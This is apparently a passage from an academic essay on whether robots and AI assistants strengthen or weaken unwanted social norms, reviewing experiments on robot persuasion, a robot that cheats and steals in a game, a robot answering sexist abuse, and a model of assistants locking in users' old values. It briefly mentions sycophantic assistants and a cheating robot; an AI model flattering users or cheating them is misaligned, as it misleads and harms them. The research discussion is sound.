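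Pepper also announced that there was a rule, whereas a robot that just shakes hands doesn't tell anyone else to do so. If machines do strengthen norms, those that remind and correct people probably do it more than those that silently conform. When the norm is unwanted, correcting people is also likely to do more damage than conforming. Willer and colleagues found that people take those who criticise a rule-breaker for true believers, so each correction makes the norm appear to have another supporter. The staff may assume that whoever programmed the robot believes in handshakes, even though the robot itself can't.

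Suppose a company's writing assistant underlines "Hi" and suggests "Dear Mr Jones", though perhaps nobody there cares about formal greetings any longer. Each employee sees the correction alone, several times a day, and never learns that her colleagues find it just as tiresome. She may well conclude that the company insists on formality and that the others accept it. If a colleague had made the same correction aloud in the office, somebody might have laughed, which would have shown her that not everyone took the rule seriously.

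Each of these experiments asked people what they personally thought was permissible and what they thought the robot would consider permissible. The first question measures personal normative beliefs, but an unwanted norm can survive even when those beliefs give it little support. To show that a machine strengthens such a norm, an experiment would have to measure what people think their colleagues do and approve of.

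### Pressure from a group of machines

Several machines that agree with one another may have more influence than one. To test this, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss in an online chat whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. Each person talked with one, three or five AI agents and knew they were artificial. The agents took the person's side on one question and opposed it on the other. Everyone received the same arguments, either from a single agent or divided among several, so hearing more arguments could not explain a difference between the groups.

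When three agents disagreed with participants, the participants moved towards the agents' view by an average of half a point on a six-point scale. With a single agent, people moved slightly away from its view. Those who faced more than one agent also reported feeling more pressure to agree. But five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent group moved further from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with participants, five agents made the participants' views more extreme than three did. On one of the two questions, the number of agents made no difference to how far people moved towards the agents' view.

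The threshold example assumed that every additional robot counts as much as the one before. These results make that doubtful, because a few machines may persuade people while a larger number provokes resistance. Also, Song and colleagues measured opinions and how much pressure people felt, neither of which is a norm. A person can change her mind about self-driving cars without forming any view of what the people around her do or expect.

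Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, did ask about norms. Their participants read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of their $5 payment to give it. They then discussed donations with five AI agents and chose again. The agents were similar to some participants in age, ethnicity, gender and occupation, and different from the others.

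People whose agents resembled them raised their average gift from $0.23 to $1.04, and 8 of 13 gave more than before. Among the other participants, the average rose from $0.16 to $0.38, which could be chance, and 4 of 16 gave more. Those with similar agents also believed more strongly that the group donated and that it thought one ought to, beliefs that correspond closely to an empirical and a normative expectation. One participant said of the software agents, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same".

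This study is the best sign so far that people can form expectations about a group from the behaviour of machines and act on them with their own money, but it is very small. All 29 participants talked to agents, so part of the increase may have come from spending half an hour on the subject of children in need. The agents also argued for donating, rather than only saying that they would donate. The questions about norms concerned a group made up largely of agents, so a participant could agree that "the group" donates without changing her view of her neighbours.

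The difference between similar and dissimilar agents is harder to explain away, because both sets argued for donating. It is a problem for anyone who designs a machine to fit in. A local accent and manners may make an assistant more pleasant to deal with, but the more it seems like a member of the group, the more people may treat its conduct as the group's own.

| Experiment | Participants | Personal opinion | Beliefs about a group | Conduct |
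|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asks which computer to destroy or knock over | 60 and 58 | Yes | No | No |
| Robot refuses to steal, or asks which box | 80 | Yes | No | No |
| One, three or five agents discuss social questions | 93 | Yes | No, only felt pressure | No |
| Five agents discuss donations | 29 | No | Yes, a group that included the agents | Yes, small donations |

None of these experiments measured whether machines make dissenters keep quiet. In Song and colleagues' chat, a host asked participants for their opinions, so they couldn't avoid the subject as they might at work. The pressure people reported makes it plausible that dissenters would keep quiet, and silence matters a great deal when a norm rests on a misjudgment, as it did among the Saudi husbands who rarely discussed women's work with their friends. A robot's manner may also help people talk. Yasseri and colleagues cite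 experiments in which socially expressive robots improved conversation among the people they worked with. Whether a robot that shakes hands makes it harder to complain about handshakes may therefore depend on what else the robot does.

### One design in many places

A manufacturer can install an old custom in thousands of offices at once, whereas a person who keeps it alive does so in only one. If most offices still shake hands when the designers collect their data, the robot will shake hands everywhere, including in an office that has just managed to stop. The robot is then no longer following that office's norm, and if the staff feel obliged to shake its hand, it may bring the custom back.

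Jackson suggests that if all self-driving cars kept the same distance from the car in front, human drivers might begin to keep that distance too, but he reports no measurements. He expects talking robots to have more influence than cars, because people treat these robots as social beings.

There is better evidence that AI systems make people's writing more alike. Yasseri and colleagues cite recent findings that large language models, the systems behind most AI assistants, have this effect on the people who use them. Customs expressed in writing, such as forms of address, would probably lose some local variety too. That would make an unwanted norm harder to abandon, because communities often find alternatives by watching someone who already does things differently.

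Systems that learn from their users can also reinforce the habits they have learnt, because decisions that people make with an AI system's help become training data for its next version. This could easily happen at Coggins and Steinert's company. Suppose a design assistant records the staff's choice of a masculine voice, then proposes masculine voices for similar robots, and busy designers accept them. The next version learns from data in which almost every such robot sounds like a man. Yasseri and colleagues warn that, over time, loops like this may make discriminatory outcomes seem normal by making them look efficient or objective.

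In an experiment on gender stereotypes, Cui and Yasseri told teams that their manager was either a person or an AI, and either male, female or of unspecified gender. Team members who had not received an award judged female AI managers particularly harshly. Their expectations about women evidently carried over to AI managers labeled female, which supports part of Coggins and Steinert's account. But the first premise requires the reverse effect, that working under a masculine robot makes people judge their female colleagues more harshly, and the experiment doesn't show this.

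### What a direct test would involve

Participants spent less than an hour on these experiments, and many only watched a video or read a few lines. None of the experiments tracked an unwanted norm in a real community before and after machines arrived. A company with many similar offices could run such a study by introducing robots at different times, chosen at random, with some robots that shake hands and some that have no arms. Researchers would ask staff beforehand, and again after several months, how often they shake hands, how often they think their colleagues do, and how many colleagues they think would mind if someone stopped. They would also record handshakes between people, since the robots could easily change how people greet robots without changing how they greet each other.

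Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate over many rounds, with or without automatic braking or steering. The researchers tracked who gave way to whom, and continued to do so after switching the assistance off. They found effects on reciprocity between the drivers that a measure of immediate performance would have missed. The follow-up is worth copying in an office, where researchers could remove the robots and see what people do the following week.

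### An assistant that holds on to old values

AI personal assistants could have a slower effect that no short experiment would detect. Suppose a manager has always asked the one woman on her team to take the minutes. Her assistant has learnt this and fills in the woman's name whenever the manager arranges a meeting. The manager has begun to think that everyone should take a turn, but she may keep accepting the name because it is already filled in.

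In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind use a mathematical model to study this kind of influence. The danger, which they call "value lock-in", is that people remain attached to old values because their assistants keep reflecting those values back to them.

The model represents values as points in a space. V is the set of values that the user holds now, and M is the assistant's model of those values. E, which they call the environment, is the set of values that would serve her best in present conditions, and it changes as society does. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, each step brings two changes:

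change in M = l(V − M)

change in V = a(M − V) + u(E − V)

The assistant's learning rate l is the share of the gap between its model and the user's actual values that it closes at each step. The user's own learning rate u is the share of the gap between her values and the environment that she closes by experience. The assistant's influence a pulls her back towards M, which is a kind of average of her past. (Tomašev and colleagues call a "alignment strength", although they note that the term is unusual and that one could also see it as a type of influence.)

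Suppose the environment drifts by a constant amount at every step. After a while the user and the assistant drift at the same speed, each some way behind. The assistant closes a share l of its gap at each step, so to keep pace it must be 1/l steps' worth of drift behind the user. It therefore pulls her back by a/l of one step's drift. To move forward at full speed all the same, she has to be far enough behind the environment for its pull to cover both the drift and the assistant's drag. Her lag, measured in steps of drift, comes to

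(1 + a/l)/u, which is the same as (a + l)/(l × u).

With u = 0.05, the lag is:

| Assistant's influence | l = 0.1 | l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| a = 0.1 | 40 steps | 24 steps |
| a = 0.4 | 100 steps | 36 steps |

Without an assistant's influence, the user's values lag 20 steps behind the world. In the simulations, the assistant's influence (a) and learning rate (l) are both 0.1 by default, which increases the lag to 40 steps. Raising the influence to 0.4 increases it to 100. An assistant that learns five times as fast adds far less lag, and one that kept up with her perfectly would add none, because it would not pull her back toward values she no longer held.

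The user may not notice this. In the model, she uses the assistant more the better it matches her current values, and the gap between the assistant and those values depends on l but not on a. An assistant that keeps her 100 steps behind the world therefore fits her as well as one that keeps her 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They add that a sycophantic assistant, which seems to agree with its user more than it does, would make the trap harder to escape.

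They also simulated sudden changes in a population of, by default, 1,000 users, each with an assistant. The environment jumped by 0.8 units in a space where each value runs from −1 to 1, and they counted the steps until people were doing 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when the assistants had more influence, and much longer when that influence was above 0.25 and the assistants' learning rate was below 0.1. In a smaller simulation with a jump of 1.5, users with a = 0.1 recovered quickly after a severe initial setback, while those with a = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

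Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but that simulation ran for only 150 steps. Under the model's equations, once the environment stops moving, the assistant eventually catches up with the user and its drag disappears. At the default learning rates, after the first few steps, a user with no assistant halves her remaining distance from the new environment about every 14 steps. With an assistant, halving the distance takes about 31 steps at a = 0.1 and about 89 at a = 0.5. "Lock-in" in this simple version is therefore a long delay, though for people living under a harmful norm it may last most of a working life.

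The delay grows if people's values also shape the environment, as they must where social norms are concerned. In another version of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate k, while outside forces such as new technology push them forward. The whole society then changes at a fraction of the speed that the outside forces alone would produce:

1/(1 + (k/u)(1 + a/l)).

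As an illustration, if k and u are both 0.05, society moves at half speed without the assistants' influence, at a third with a = 0.1 and l = 0.1, and at a sixth with a = 0.4. People hold on to old values, so institutions change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

In a further extension, every assistant also pulls its user towards a single set of values its developer chose. Differences between local communities then shrink even when people have little influence on each other. A developer could in principle choose values that help a community drop a bad norm, but the same values would reach communities that had not decided to drop it.

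### How far the lock-in model applies

The model shows what would follow if assistants pulled people back towards their earlier values, but not whether they do or how strongly. Tomašev and colleagues chose the value of a, like the other settings, and didn't measure it in users. They cite one experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. But those systems argued for a particular view. An assistant that fills in the same name for the minutes doesn't, and the experiments didn't measure how much influence it has.

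A second difficulty is that people in the model always do better by following the environment, E, whichever direction it takes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that real changes can be harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections. An assistant that held people to their earlier values might then protect them. This objection has less force when a community has clearly decided that it wants a norm gone, because that decision sets the direction. But in an office divided over handshakes, nobody can say where E is.

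The model also concerns personal values, which are only part of what sustains a norm. In the office where everyone secretly dislikes handshakes, people's values have already changed. An assistant that knew this would have an accurate model of each user and no reason to defend the custom. In the equations, the assistant learns directly from V, the user's true values, but a real assistant learns largely from what she says and does. In that office she shakes hands every day without complaint, so the assistant would conclude that she likes it. The danger here comes less from old data than from conduct that never matched her opinions, and a faster learning rate would only lead the assistant to the wrong conclusion sooner.

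The lock-in hypothesis is most plausible for someone like the manager with the minutes, who is changing her mind while her assistant acts on her habits many times a week. It is much less plausible for a lobby robot that has no model of anyone's values.

### Norms that compliant machines create

The first premise assumes that when a machine complies, the norm otherwise stays as it was. Coggins and Steinert themselves doubt this, since one of their seven troubles is that robots can create new norms even if their designers only wanted them to follow existing ones.

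Suppose the office robot shakes hands as the staff do. They have no custom for whether to take its hand, so they have to decide. If most of them take it, walking past the robot may start to look rude, and its compliance will have extended the norm by adding a second unwanted greeting. Or people may find shaking hands with a machine so silly that they stop taking the ritual seriously with each other, in which case the robot will have helped to end the norm.

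Jackson's self-driving cars could change a norm in the same way. Each car would follow at a distance that human drivers already consider acceptable, so no car would break a norm. But some human drivers follow much more closely than others. If thousands of cars all kept the same distance, drivers might come to see it as a rule rather than one of a range of acceptable distances, and resent anybody who kept a different one.

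## What happens when a machine breaks the norm?

Suppose a visitor offers to shake hands and the office robot keeps its arm by its side. According to the second premise of the dilemma, this causes social tension. That tension can mean several things, each of which harms different people.

The visitor may feel snubbed and trust the robot less. If enough people complain or avoid the robot, the company has wasted its money and the manufacturer may lose a customer. Colleagues may also quarrel over it. At the company Coggins and Steinert describe, a man who is tired of the robot's reminders to respect women in charge might blame his manager for them, and she would suffer for a decision somebody else made. People may also defend the norm more fiercely because a machine has challenged it, much as thousands of people in Meru defied a ban on cutting that they saw as colonial. Such a backlash harms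 everyone who wanted the norm gone, including people who never encountered the robot.

Researchers have measured discomfort and trust many times, but there is only indirect evidence about complaints, quarrels and backlash.

### A robot that cheats at a game

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo with a robot that plainly misbehaved. The researchers recruited 62 people and used the data from 60. Each person played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, taking turns with it to find household objects in a laboratory. Participants thought they would earn $2 for each object they found. The researchers had asked them to keep their voices down, supposedly because colleagues nearby were analysing sound.

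For half of the participants, Fetch played fairly. For the others, it rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", kept searching during the participant's turn, and celebrated a find with a loud noise. On its last turn, it moved a cup from the participant's bin to its own.

People who faced the cheating robot reported more discomfort than the others (14.8 against 11.6, on a scale from 6 to 30). They were also less willing to rely on the robot in future (12.6 against 14.7, on a scale from 5 to 25) and enjoyed the game less (35.0 against 37.6, on a scale from 9 to 45). The difference in discomfort is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. The other two differences are about half a standard deviation each and only just reached statistical significance. Even after the robot stole from them, people on average still enjoyed the game, and their discomfort stayed below the middle of the scale. *Examining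 the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the cheating robot seemed less competent, although in the thesis that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Only 25 participants had usable readings from the hand sensors. Those who faced the cheating robot showed signs of arousal in their skin more often during the robot's four offences than while they sat reading. The other group showed no such difference. But arousal doesn't necessarily mean distress. On video, the people who faced the cheating robot showed more anger, surprise and amusement than the others, and they talked more.

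It is hard to say how much of this came from the broken norms, because the cheating robot usually won and the fair one usually lost. Some participants may have enjoyed the game less just because they lost.

### From stolen cups to handshakes

These results apply only partly to unwanted norms, because hardly anyone wants to drop the rule against robots stealing. When Fetch took the cup, it broke a rule that its opponent valued. But someone who wishes the office would give up handshakes may be relieved when a robot doesn't offer one.

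Participants also rated how much each offence bothered them. The average rating was above the midpoint of the scale only for the stolen cup and the overrun turn, where they directly lost something. The damaged boxes and the noise bothered them less, although both affected what they thought of the robot. A visitor loses nothing from a withheld handshake unless he takes it as an insult, so it will probably bother most people less than the theft did.

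Other experiments have the same limitation. Lawrence's thesis reviews 69 studies of robots and social norms, and a journal later published a version of the review as *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025). In the thesis, the studies of robots that broke norms dealt mostly with communication (14 studies), navigation (11) and personal distance (9). For example, robots spoke impolitely, passed people on the wrong side or approached from an uncomfortable direction. People generally preferred robots that kept these norms, but there is no sign that they wanted to abandon the norms. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2023) notes that experimental results favour norm-following robots but cover only specific scenarios.

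People may judge robots differently from how they judge each other. Lawrence cites an experiment by Joosse and others in which people reacted less when a robot came too close than when a person did. In another, by Haring and others, people reacted more strongly to a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors than to a human who cheated. Korman and others found that people tend to dismiss a robot's offences as unintended or implausible.

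If the staff assume that a robot with its arm by its side is broken, they won't take offence, but they won't see any challenge to the handshake either. In the threshold example, such a robot would have a weight close to zero. A deviation probably has to look deliberate to weaken a norm, and looking deliberate also makes it more likely to offend.

### A robot that answers back

Katie Winkle, who studies social robots at Uppsala University, has tested robots that break the old expectation that women should stay polite when someone insults them, a norm many people want gone. Everyday assistants such as Siri fit that expectation. In Uppsala University's *Social robots can help breaking norms* (2024), she describes them as submissive and female by design, answering just as politely when the user is rude or shouts.

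In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), Winkle, Melsión and colleagues showed 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school videos of Sara, a robot with a woman's face and voice. Sara encourages two young people to study robotics and says that the future is too important to be left to men. One of them, a young man, insults the robot. In the version for older pupils, he also says that girls should be in the kitchen.

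Sara then gives one of three replies. In one video it says it won't respond, which was one of Siri's real answers to abuse at the time. In another it argues that teams of men and women make better robots. In the third it calls him an idiot ("stupid" in the version for younger pupils) and says it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls found the robot Sara most credible when it argued, less credible when it replied with an insult, and least credible when it refused to respond. Boys' ratings didn't differ between the replies. So the robot lost no credibility by departing from feminine politeness, and it gained some among girls.

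The pupils also said how far they agreed with four statements before and after the video, on a scale from 0 to 4. Five averages changed significantly:

| Pupils | Sara's reply | Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | Argument | Girls find computer science and robots harder to understand | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Girls | Insult | It is important to encourage girls to study them | 2.57 | 2.89 |
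| Girls | Insult | I am interested in learning more about robotics | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| Boys | Argument | I am interested in learning more about robotics | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Boys | Refusal to respond | I am interested in learning more about robotics | 2.68 | 2.35 |

Winkle and colleagues present the first row, a fall of a quarter of a point among 41 boys, as a reduction in gender bias. There were at least 24 such comparisons (boys and girls, three replies and four statements), and about one would look significant by chance alone. The researchers also compared each group only with itself, so they didn't test whether the argument changed boys' minds more than the other replies did.

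Interest in robotics fell in every group, perhaps because the pupils were bored, but among girls the fall was significant only after the insult. Winkle and colleagues suggest that girls who already doubted their technical ability may have imagined the robot berating them too. In a preliminary reading of the girls' comments, those who wrote in Swedish more often found the insult too harsh, while those who wrote in English tended to approve of it.

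In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Participants again found Sara more credible when it argued than when it refused to respond, and this time the effect held for men as well as women. The evidence about the insult was inconclusive. Attitudes to women in computing hardly changed, whichever reply people saw. The researchers suggest that children change their minds more easily than adults, but the earlier fall in boys' bias may also have been a fluke.

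The researchers also asked how Sara should respond to such behaviour, offering four options, none of them a reasoned argument. Sympathy without an apology was the most popular choice in all three countries. Retaliation came second in the United States and Sweden and last in Japan. About a quarter of the Japanese women chose sympathy with an apology, but no women in the other two countries did. Robots with the same manner everywhere would probably cause more friction in some countries than in others.

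### Complaints and quarrels

The standard refusal to respond also drew complaints. Of the 79 adults who saw it, 20 thought Sara should have engaged more with what the young man said. The second premise is about the tension after a norm is broken, but following an unpopular norm may also annoy people, so a fair comparison would count both kinds of complaint.

None of these experiments recorded whether people stopped using a machine. In the Waterloo questionnaire, people said how willing they were to rely on the robot, which only predicts what they would do. Companies care most about losing users. Winkle and colleagues cite a UNESCO report's argument that businesses are unlikely to redesign their obliging female assistants until research shows that users won't mind. Sara's credibility is somewhat reassuring, but it was measured with a single short video, and a user who found one sharp reply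 refreshing might tire of such replies within a week.

Some of the adults worried about conflict among the people in the room. Four of the 12 Swedish women who saw the insulting reply criticised it, saying it was unlikely to change the young man's mind and could make women there uncomfortable if the situation escalated. An American woman who saw the reasoned reply wanted the robot to make sure the young woman beside him felt supported. These people were watching a video, and nobody has yet observed the conflicts they worried about.

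### Did the norm itself change?

Neither of Winkle's experiments shows that a norm changed. Credibility is a judgment about Sara. The statement that girls find computing harder is about ability, and the statement that it is important to encourage them expresses a personal normative belief. The norm Sara broke concerns how a woman should respond to abuse. To find out whether that norm had weakened, the researchers could have asked the pupils how a girl in Sara's position ought to answer and how they expected their classmates to judge her if she argued back.

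People also may not follow a robot's good example. The later study cites an experiment in Japan by Maeda and others. People who had watched a person clean up litter were less inclined to litter, while those who had watched a robot clean up felt less guilty about littering. Perhaps they concluded that litter was the robot's job. Staff who hear a robot stand up to a rude colleague might similarly conclude that they don't have to.

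Winkle's participants were all onlookers, and the young man was an actor, so the results don't show how a real offender would react. Chin and others, working in Korea, studied how people react when a software agent replies to their abuse. Their results suggest that sympathetic replies make offenders feel most guilty, but nearly all of those replies included an apology. A female robot that apologises to someone who has just abused it confirms the expectation that women put up with abuse. The replies that make offenders feel most guilty could therefore strengthen that norm among onlookers.

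### Rebuking people who follow the norm

When Sara broke the norm of feminine politeness, it was defending another norm, because it was responding to abuse that most viewers would condemn. An office robot that doesn't shake hands breaks a norm without criticising anybody. If it tells two colleagues to stop shaking hands, it rebukes them for following a norm, which is likely to cause more offence. The company that Coggins and Steinert describe has both options. A feminine voice only departs from what the staff expect, while the reminders about respect criticise how they behave.

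How much offence a machine causes also depends on its wording. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, studied proportionality, the idea that a rebuke should be as harsh as the misdeed deserves. They asked 31 people to play a worker who makes improper requests of a robot while a colleague is out of the room. The requests ranged from playing a harmless prank on the colleague to tampering with his pay.

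Each participant heard four styles of reply to each request. One bluntly called the request unacceptable. One formally apologised and said that "on this team, we don't ask such things". One was chummy and passive-aggressive, and one was too vague to count as a refusal. Participants expected the robot to adjust its politeness to the situation, but they found the direct and formal replies more effective and appropriate than the indirect, informal ones. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated the study online with 200 people and found stronger evidence for the same conclusions.

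Proportionality is hard to apply to an unwanted norm. The requests in these experiments broke rules, or at least good manners, whereas colleagues who shake hands are doing what the office expects. Their fault, if any, is so slight that almost any rebuke would be too harsh. The robot has more reason to speak when a man disparages his manager because she is a woman, since he does her real harm and goes against the company's own commitment to equality.

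The formal reply appeals to what the team already does, so a robot can't truthfully say "we" don't shake hands in an office where everyone does. If the staff have agreed at a meeting to stop, the robot could remind them of their own decision rather than offer its opinion. If everyone dislikes the custom only in secret, there is no such agreement to mention.

Some people doubt that robots should rebuke anyone. Mott and colleagues cite evidence that people expect to have more power over a robot than over a person in the same role, and participants in the 2025 study also raised concerns about power. An unwanted norm can make a robot's rebuke even less welcome. Winkle's later study cites work by Jackson and others in which people found it more acceptable for a male robot to refuse a command than for a female one. At Coggins and Steinert's company, a robot with a feminine voice would probably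 annoy the staff more than a masculine one that used the same words, so the prejudice the company wants to end would itself be harder to challenge.

### When tension is useful

Tension can also be useful, because it can show people a habit they hadn't noticed. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023) argue that robots should subvert gender norms. They describe exhibitions in Norway and the Netherlands that displayed everyday objects such as watches, bicycles and kitchenware, so that visitors would notice how these objects confirm ideas about what is masculine and feminine. Similarly, staff who listen less carefully to women might bristle when a robot gives them instructions in a feminine voice, and then wonder why.

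People learn from the tension only if they trace it to their own habit, and they may instead decide that the robot is badly designed. The annoyed participants at Waterloo reasonably blamed Fetch, and Coggins and Steinert expect their imaginary staff to blame their robot too.

To learn from the breach, people must also have overlooked the habit until then. Staff who have agreed to stop shaking hands know that they still do it, so they learn nothing new from another awkward moment. People must already reject the norm, too. A man who thinks women shouldn't give orders will take his irritation as proof that he was right. It also matters who feels the tension. If most of it falls on the woman in charge, she suffers without learning anything, because she noticed the habit long ago.

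The closest thing to evidence that tension can be useful comes from the girls who saw Sara insult the young man, and it is ambiguous. Afterwards they agreed more strongly that it is important to encourage girls to study computing, which fits the idea that a shock makes people think. But their own interest in robotics fell. The girls were divided over the insult, so it may have persuaded some and only put others off. Girls also found Sara more credible when it argued, so a robot may be able to make the same point without insulting anyone.

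A robot has an advantage over a human manager here because its voice can be changed while its instructions stay the same. A man who questions a woman's instructions more often than a man's can say that hers were less clear. The company could have a robot give identical instructions to all the staff, in a feminine voice to some and a masculine voice to others, and then publish how often people questioned each voice. If the two voices were equally easy to understand, the staff could hardly blame the instructions for any difference.

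## How can a designer tell that a community wants a norm gone?

A robot in an office can count how often people shake hands, but it can't tell from the count whether they would like to stop, because people who secretly dislike a norm can behave in exactly the same way as people who value it.

Suppose a company has offices in Leeds, York and Hull, and in each of them 90% of the staff shake hands with visitors. The company asks everyone anonymously whether people there ought to shake hands, and whether most of their colleagues think so. These are the (invented) results:

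| Office | Shake hands | Think people ought to | Believe most colleagues think so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| York | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| Hull | 90% | 20% | 15% |

In Leeds, most people favour the handshake and know that the others do too. The norm is wanted, so the dilemma doesn't arise there.

In York, only a fifth of the staff favour it, but nearly everyone believes that most colleagues do. This is pluralistic ignorance.

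In Hull, people reject the handshake and know that their colleagues reject it too, like the staff who agreed at a meeting to stop and carried on the next morning. They may still shake hands out of habit, or each may be waiting for someone else to stop first. The company could ask them whether they would stop even if nobody else did. Those who say yes but still shake hands are probably acting out of habit.

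A norm is unwanted if most people would prefer it gone, and the survey doesn't quite establish that. An employee can think that nobody is obliged to shake hands and still enjoy doing it, so the company should also ask employees directly whether they would prefer the handshake gone. The size of the minority matters too. If 40% of an office favoured the handshake, most of the staff might still want it gone, but a robot that dropped it would displease twice as many people as in York.

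### Getting honest answers

Staff may doubt that their employer's survey is anonymous, especially in a small team where a job title is enough to identify someone. A list experiment, which the researchers used in Saudi Arabia, protects staff better because each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If a random half of the staff average 2.1 on four harmless statements, and the other half average 2.8 on a list that adds "I would like us to stop shaking hands", the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% want to stop, but nobody knows who they are.

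List experiments need a lot of people. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 1,500 people, and about 39 points in an office of 100. An estimate of 70% in that office could mean that anywhere from about a third of the staff to all of them want to stop. Pooling several offices would shrink the margin, but the estimate would no longer distinguish York from Leeds. List experiments also fail to protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, because a count of five shows that she agrees with each one.

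People can also condemn a norm publicly while privately supporting it. At the company with the robot that gives instructions, some staff may advocate equal treatment because it is the respectable view, even though they think men should lead. A survey based on what staff say they believe would then suggest that the norm is unwanted when many of them want it. A robot with a feminine voice would meet far more resistance than the designer expected, and its reminders would annoy people who disagreed with them rather than help people who had forgotten their own principles.

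A designer can look for this error by asking the same question with different degrees of anonymity. If 90% of staff condemn the norm when they sign their names, 75% when they don't, and 45% in a list experiment, many are hiding their support for it. If people are hiding their dislike of the norm, as in York, the share who condemn it should rise as anonymity improves. Private conduct is another clue. Staff who speak up for a female manager in meetings and disparage her afterwards may not mean what they say in the meetings, although they may also be disparaging her out of habit.

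### Paying people to predict one another

A different method is useful for finding out what people think their colleagues believe. Krupka and Weber introduced it in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Participants read about an action and rate how appropriate it is. They earn money if their rating matches the one that most other participants chose, which gives them a reason to predict the others' ratings rather than give their own opinion.

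*How To Start a Grassroots Movement* (2022), which used the method with participants in Karlsruhe, shows how to score the answers. A rating of very inappropriate counts as −1, somewhat inappropriate as −1/3, somewhat appropriate as 1/3 and very appropriate as 1. Suppose 40 people in York rate a colleague who refuses a visitor's hand, and 20 choose very inappropriate, 12 somewhat inappropriate, 6 somewhat appropriate and 2 very appropriate. The average is

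(−20 − 4 + 2 + 2) / 40 = −0.5,

which means that people expect one another to disapprove.

Some evidence suggests that the method works. Krupka and Weber used the ratings and people's concern for money to predict how sharing changes between versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that the ratings hardly depended on whether the rater was dividing the money, receiving it or neither. So managers and junior staff might also give similar ratings, although dividing money in a laboratory is very different from greeting a visitor.

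Small changes in a situation can greatly change how people judge an action. According to *Eliciting Social Norms*, Krupka and Weber's main result was that participants judged actions differently when the person in charge could take money from the other player. A designer should therefore ask about the precise situation the robot will face. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) applies the method to AI systems that act on people's behalf. An office could ask people to rate a colleague who refuses a handshake and, separately, a robot that refuses one.

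But the method would give the same result in York as in Leeds. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that the method measures what people believe others would approve or disapprove of, and in York nearly everyone is mistaken about this. The payment could even hide the doubts of someone who suspects the truth. If an employee thinks most of her colleagues secretly dislike handshakes but few of them realise how common the dislike is, she still earns the most by giving the conventional rating.

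The Saudi study avoided this problem by collecting the men's own opinions anonymously and then paying whoever best guessed how many had agreed. Under that scheme, the employee in York would earn more by acting on her suspicion. The designer would also learn what people think and how far they misjudge each other.

### Talking it over

Discussion groups can reveal what a questionnaire misses, such as whether some staff value the handshake as a mark of respect, or want to keep it only for important clients. In York, however, a discussion could easily mislead the staff. If someone politely says that a proper greeting matters and the others nod, everyone may leave more convinced than before that the office likes shaking hands. Someone afraid of seeming insincere may even criticise a colleague who objects to the handshake, as Willer and colleagues' work on false enforcement suggests.

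The company can reduce this risk by collecting anonymous answers first and opening the discussion with the results. Sharing the results will probably change what the company is trying to measure, because people in York will learn what their colleagues think. The company might welcome that change, but its survey will be out of date after the meeting.

### What machines learn from

Most methods for teaching norms to machines record what people do and what they demand of each other. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose starting with a catalogue. They define a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community demand of each other and in fact follow, and write it as

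N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩.

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D indicates whether the norm prescribes or forbids the action, f is how strongly people demand compliance, and P is how widely they comply.

This catalogue does not record whether people want the norm gone, so York and Leeds would have the same entry. Hull's entry would differ because people there no longer demand handshakes from each other.

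To fill the catalogue, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a restaurant, and asked them to type what one is "supposed to do here" or not allowed to do. People can quickly name rules when asked this way. An employee in York would probably type "shake hands", because she knows the rule as well as anyone in Leeds does.

People from the community then improve the catalogue through a game in which the robot proposes what it would do in a situation and they correct it. Malle and colleagues hope the game will also lead people to notice and discuss contradictions in their own norms, and that the robot can ask about conflicting corrections. But the corrections in York might not conflict. If the robot proposed keeping its arm by its side, each person might call that rude because she assumed her colleagues considered it rude. Malle and colleagues hadn't yet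 fully tested the approach. They consider it misleading for a robot to learn by observation alone.

Designers can also draw norms from fiction. Nahian and others used children's stories to train a model that distinguishes normal from abnormal behaviour, which can then steer another system as it learns by trial and error. Stories are convenient because they often show which conduct their writers approve of. But a story from twenty years ago may teach manners that parents have since given up, and newer stories would show a change of opinion only after people had begun to express it.

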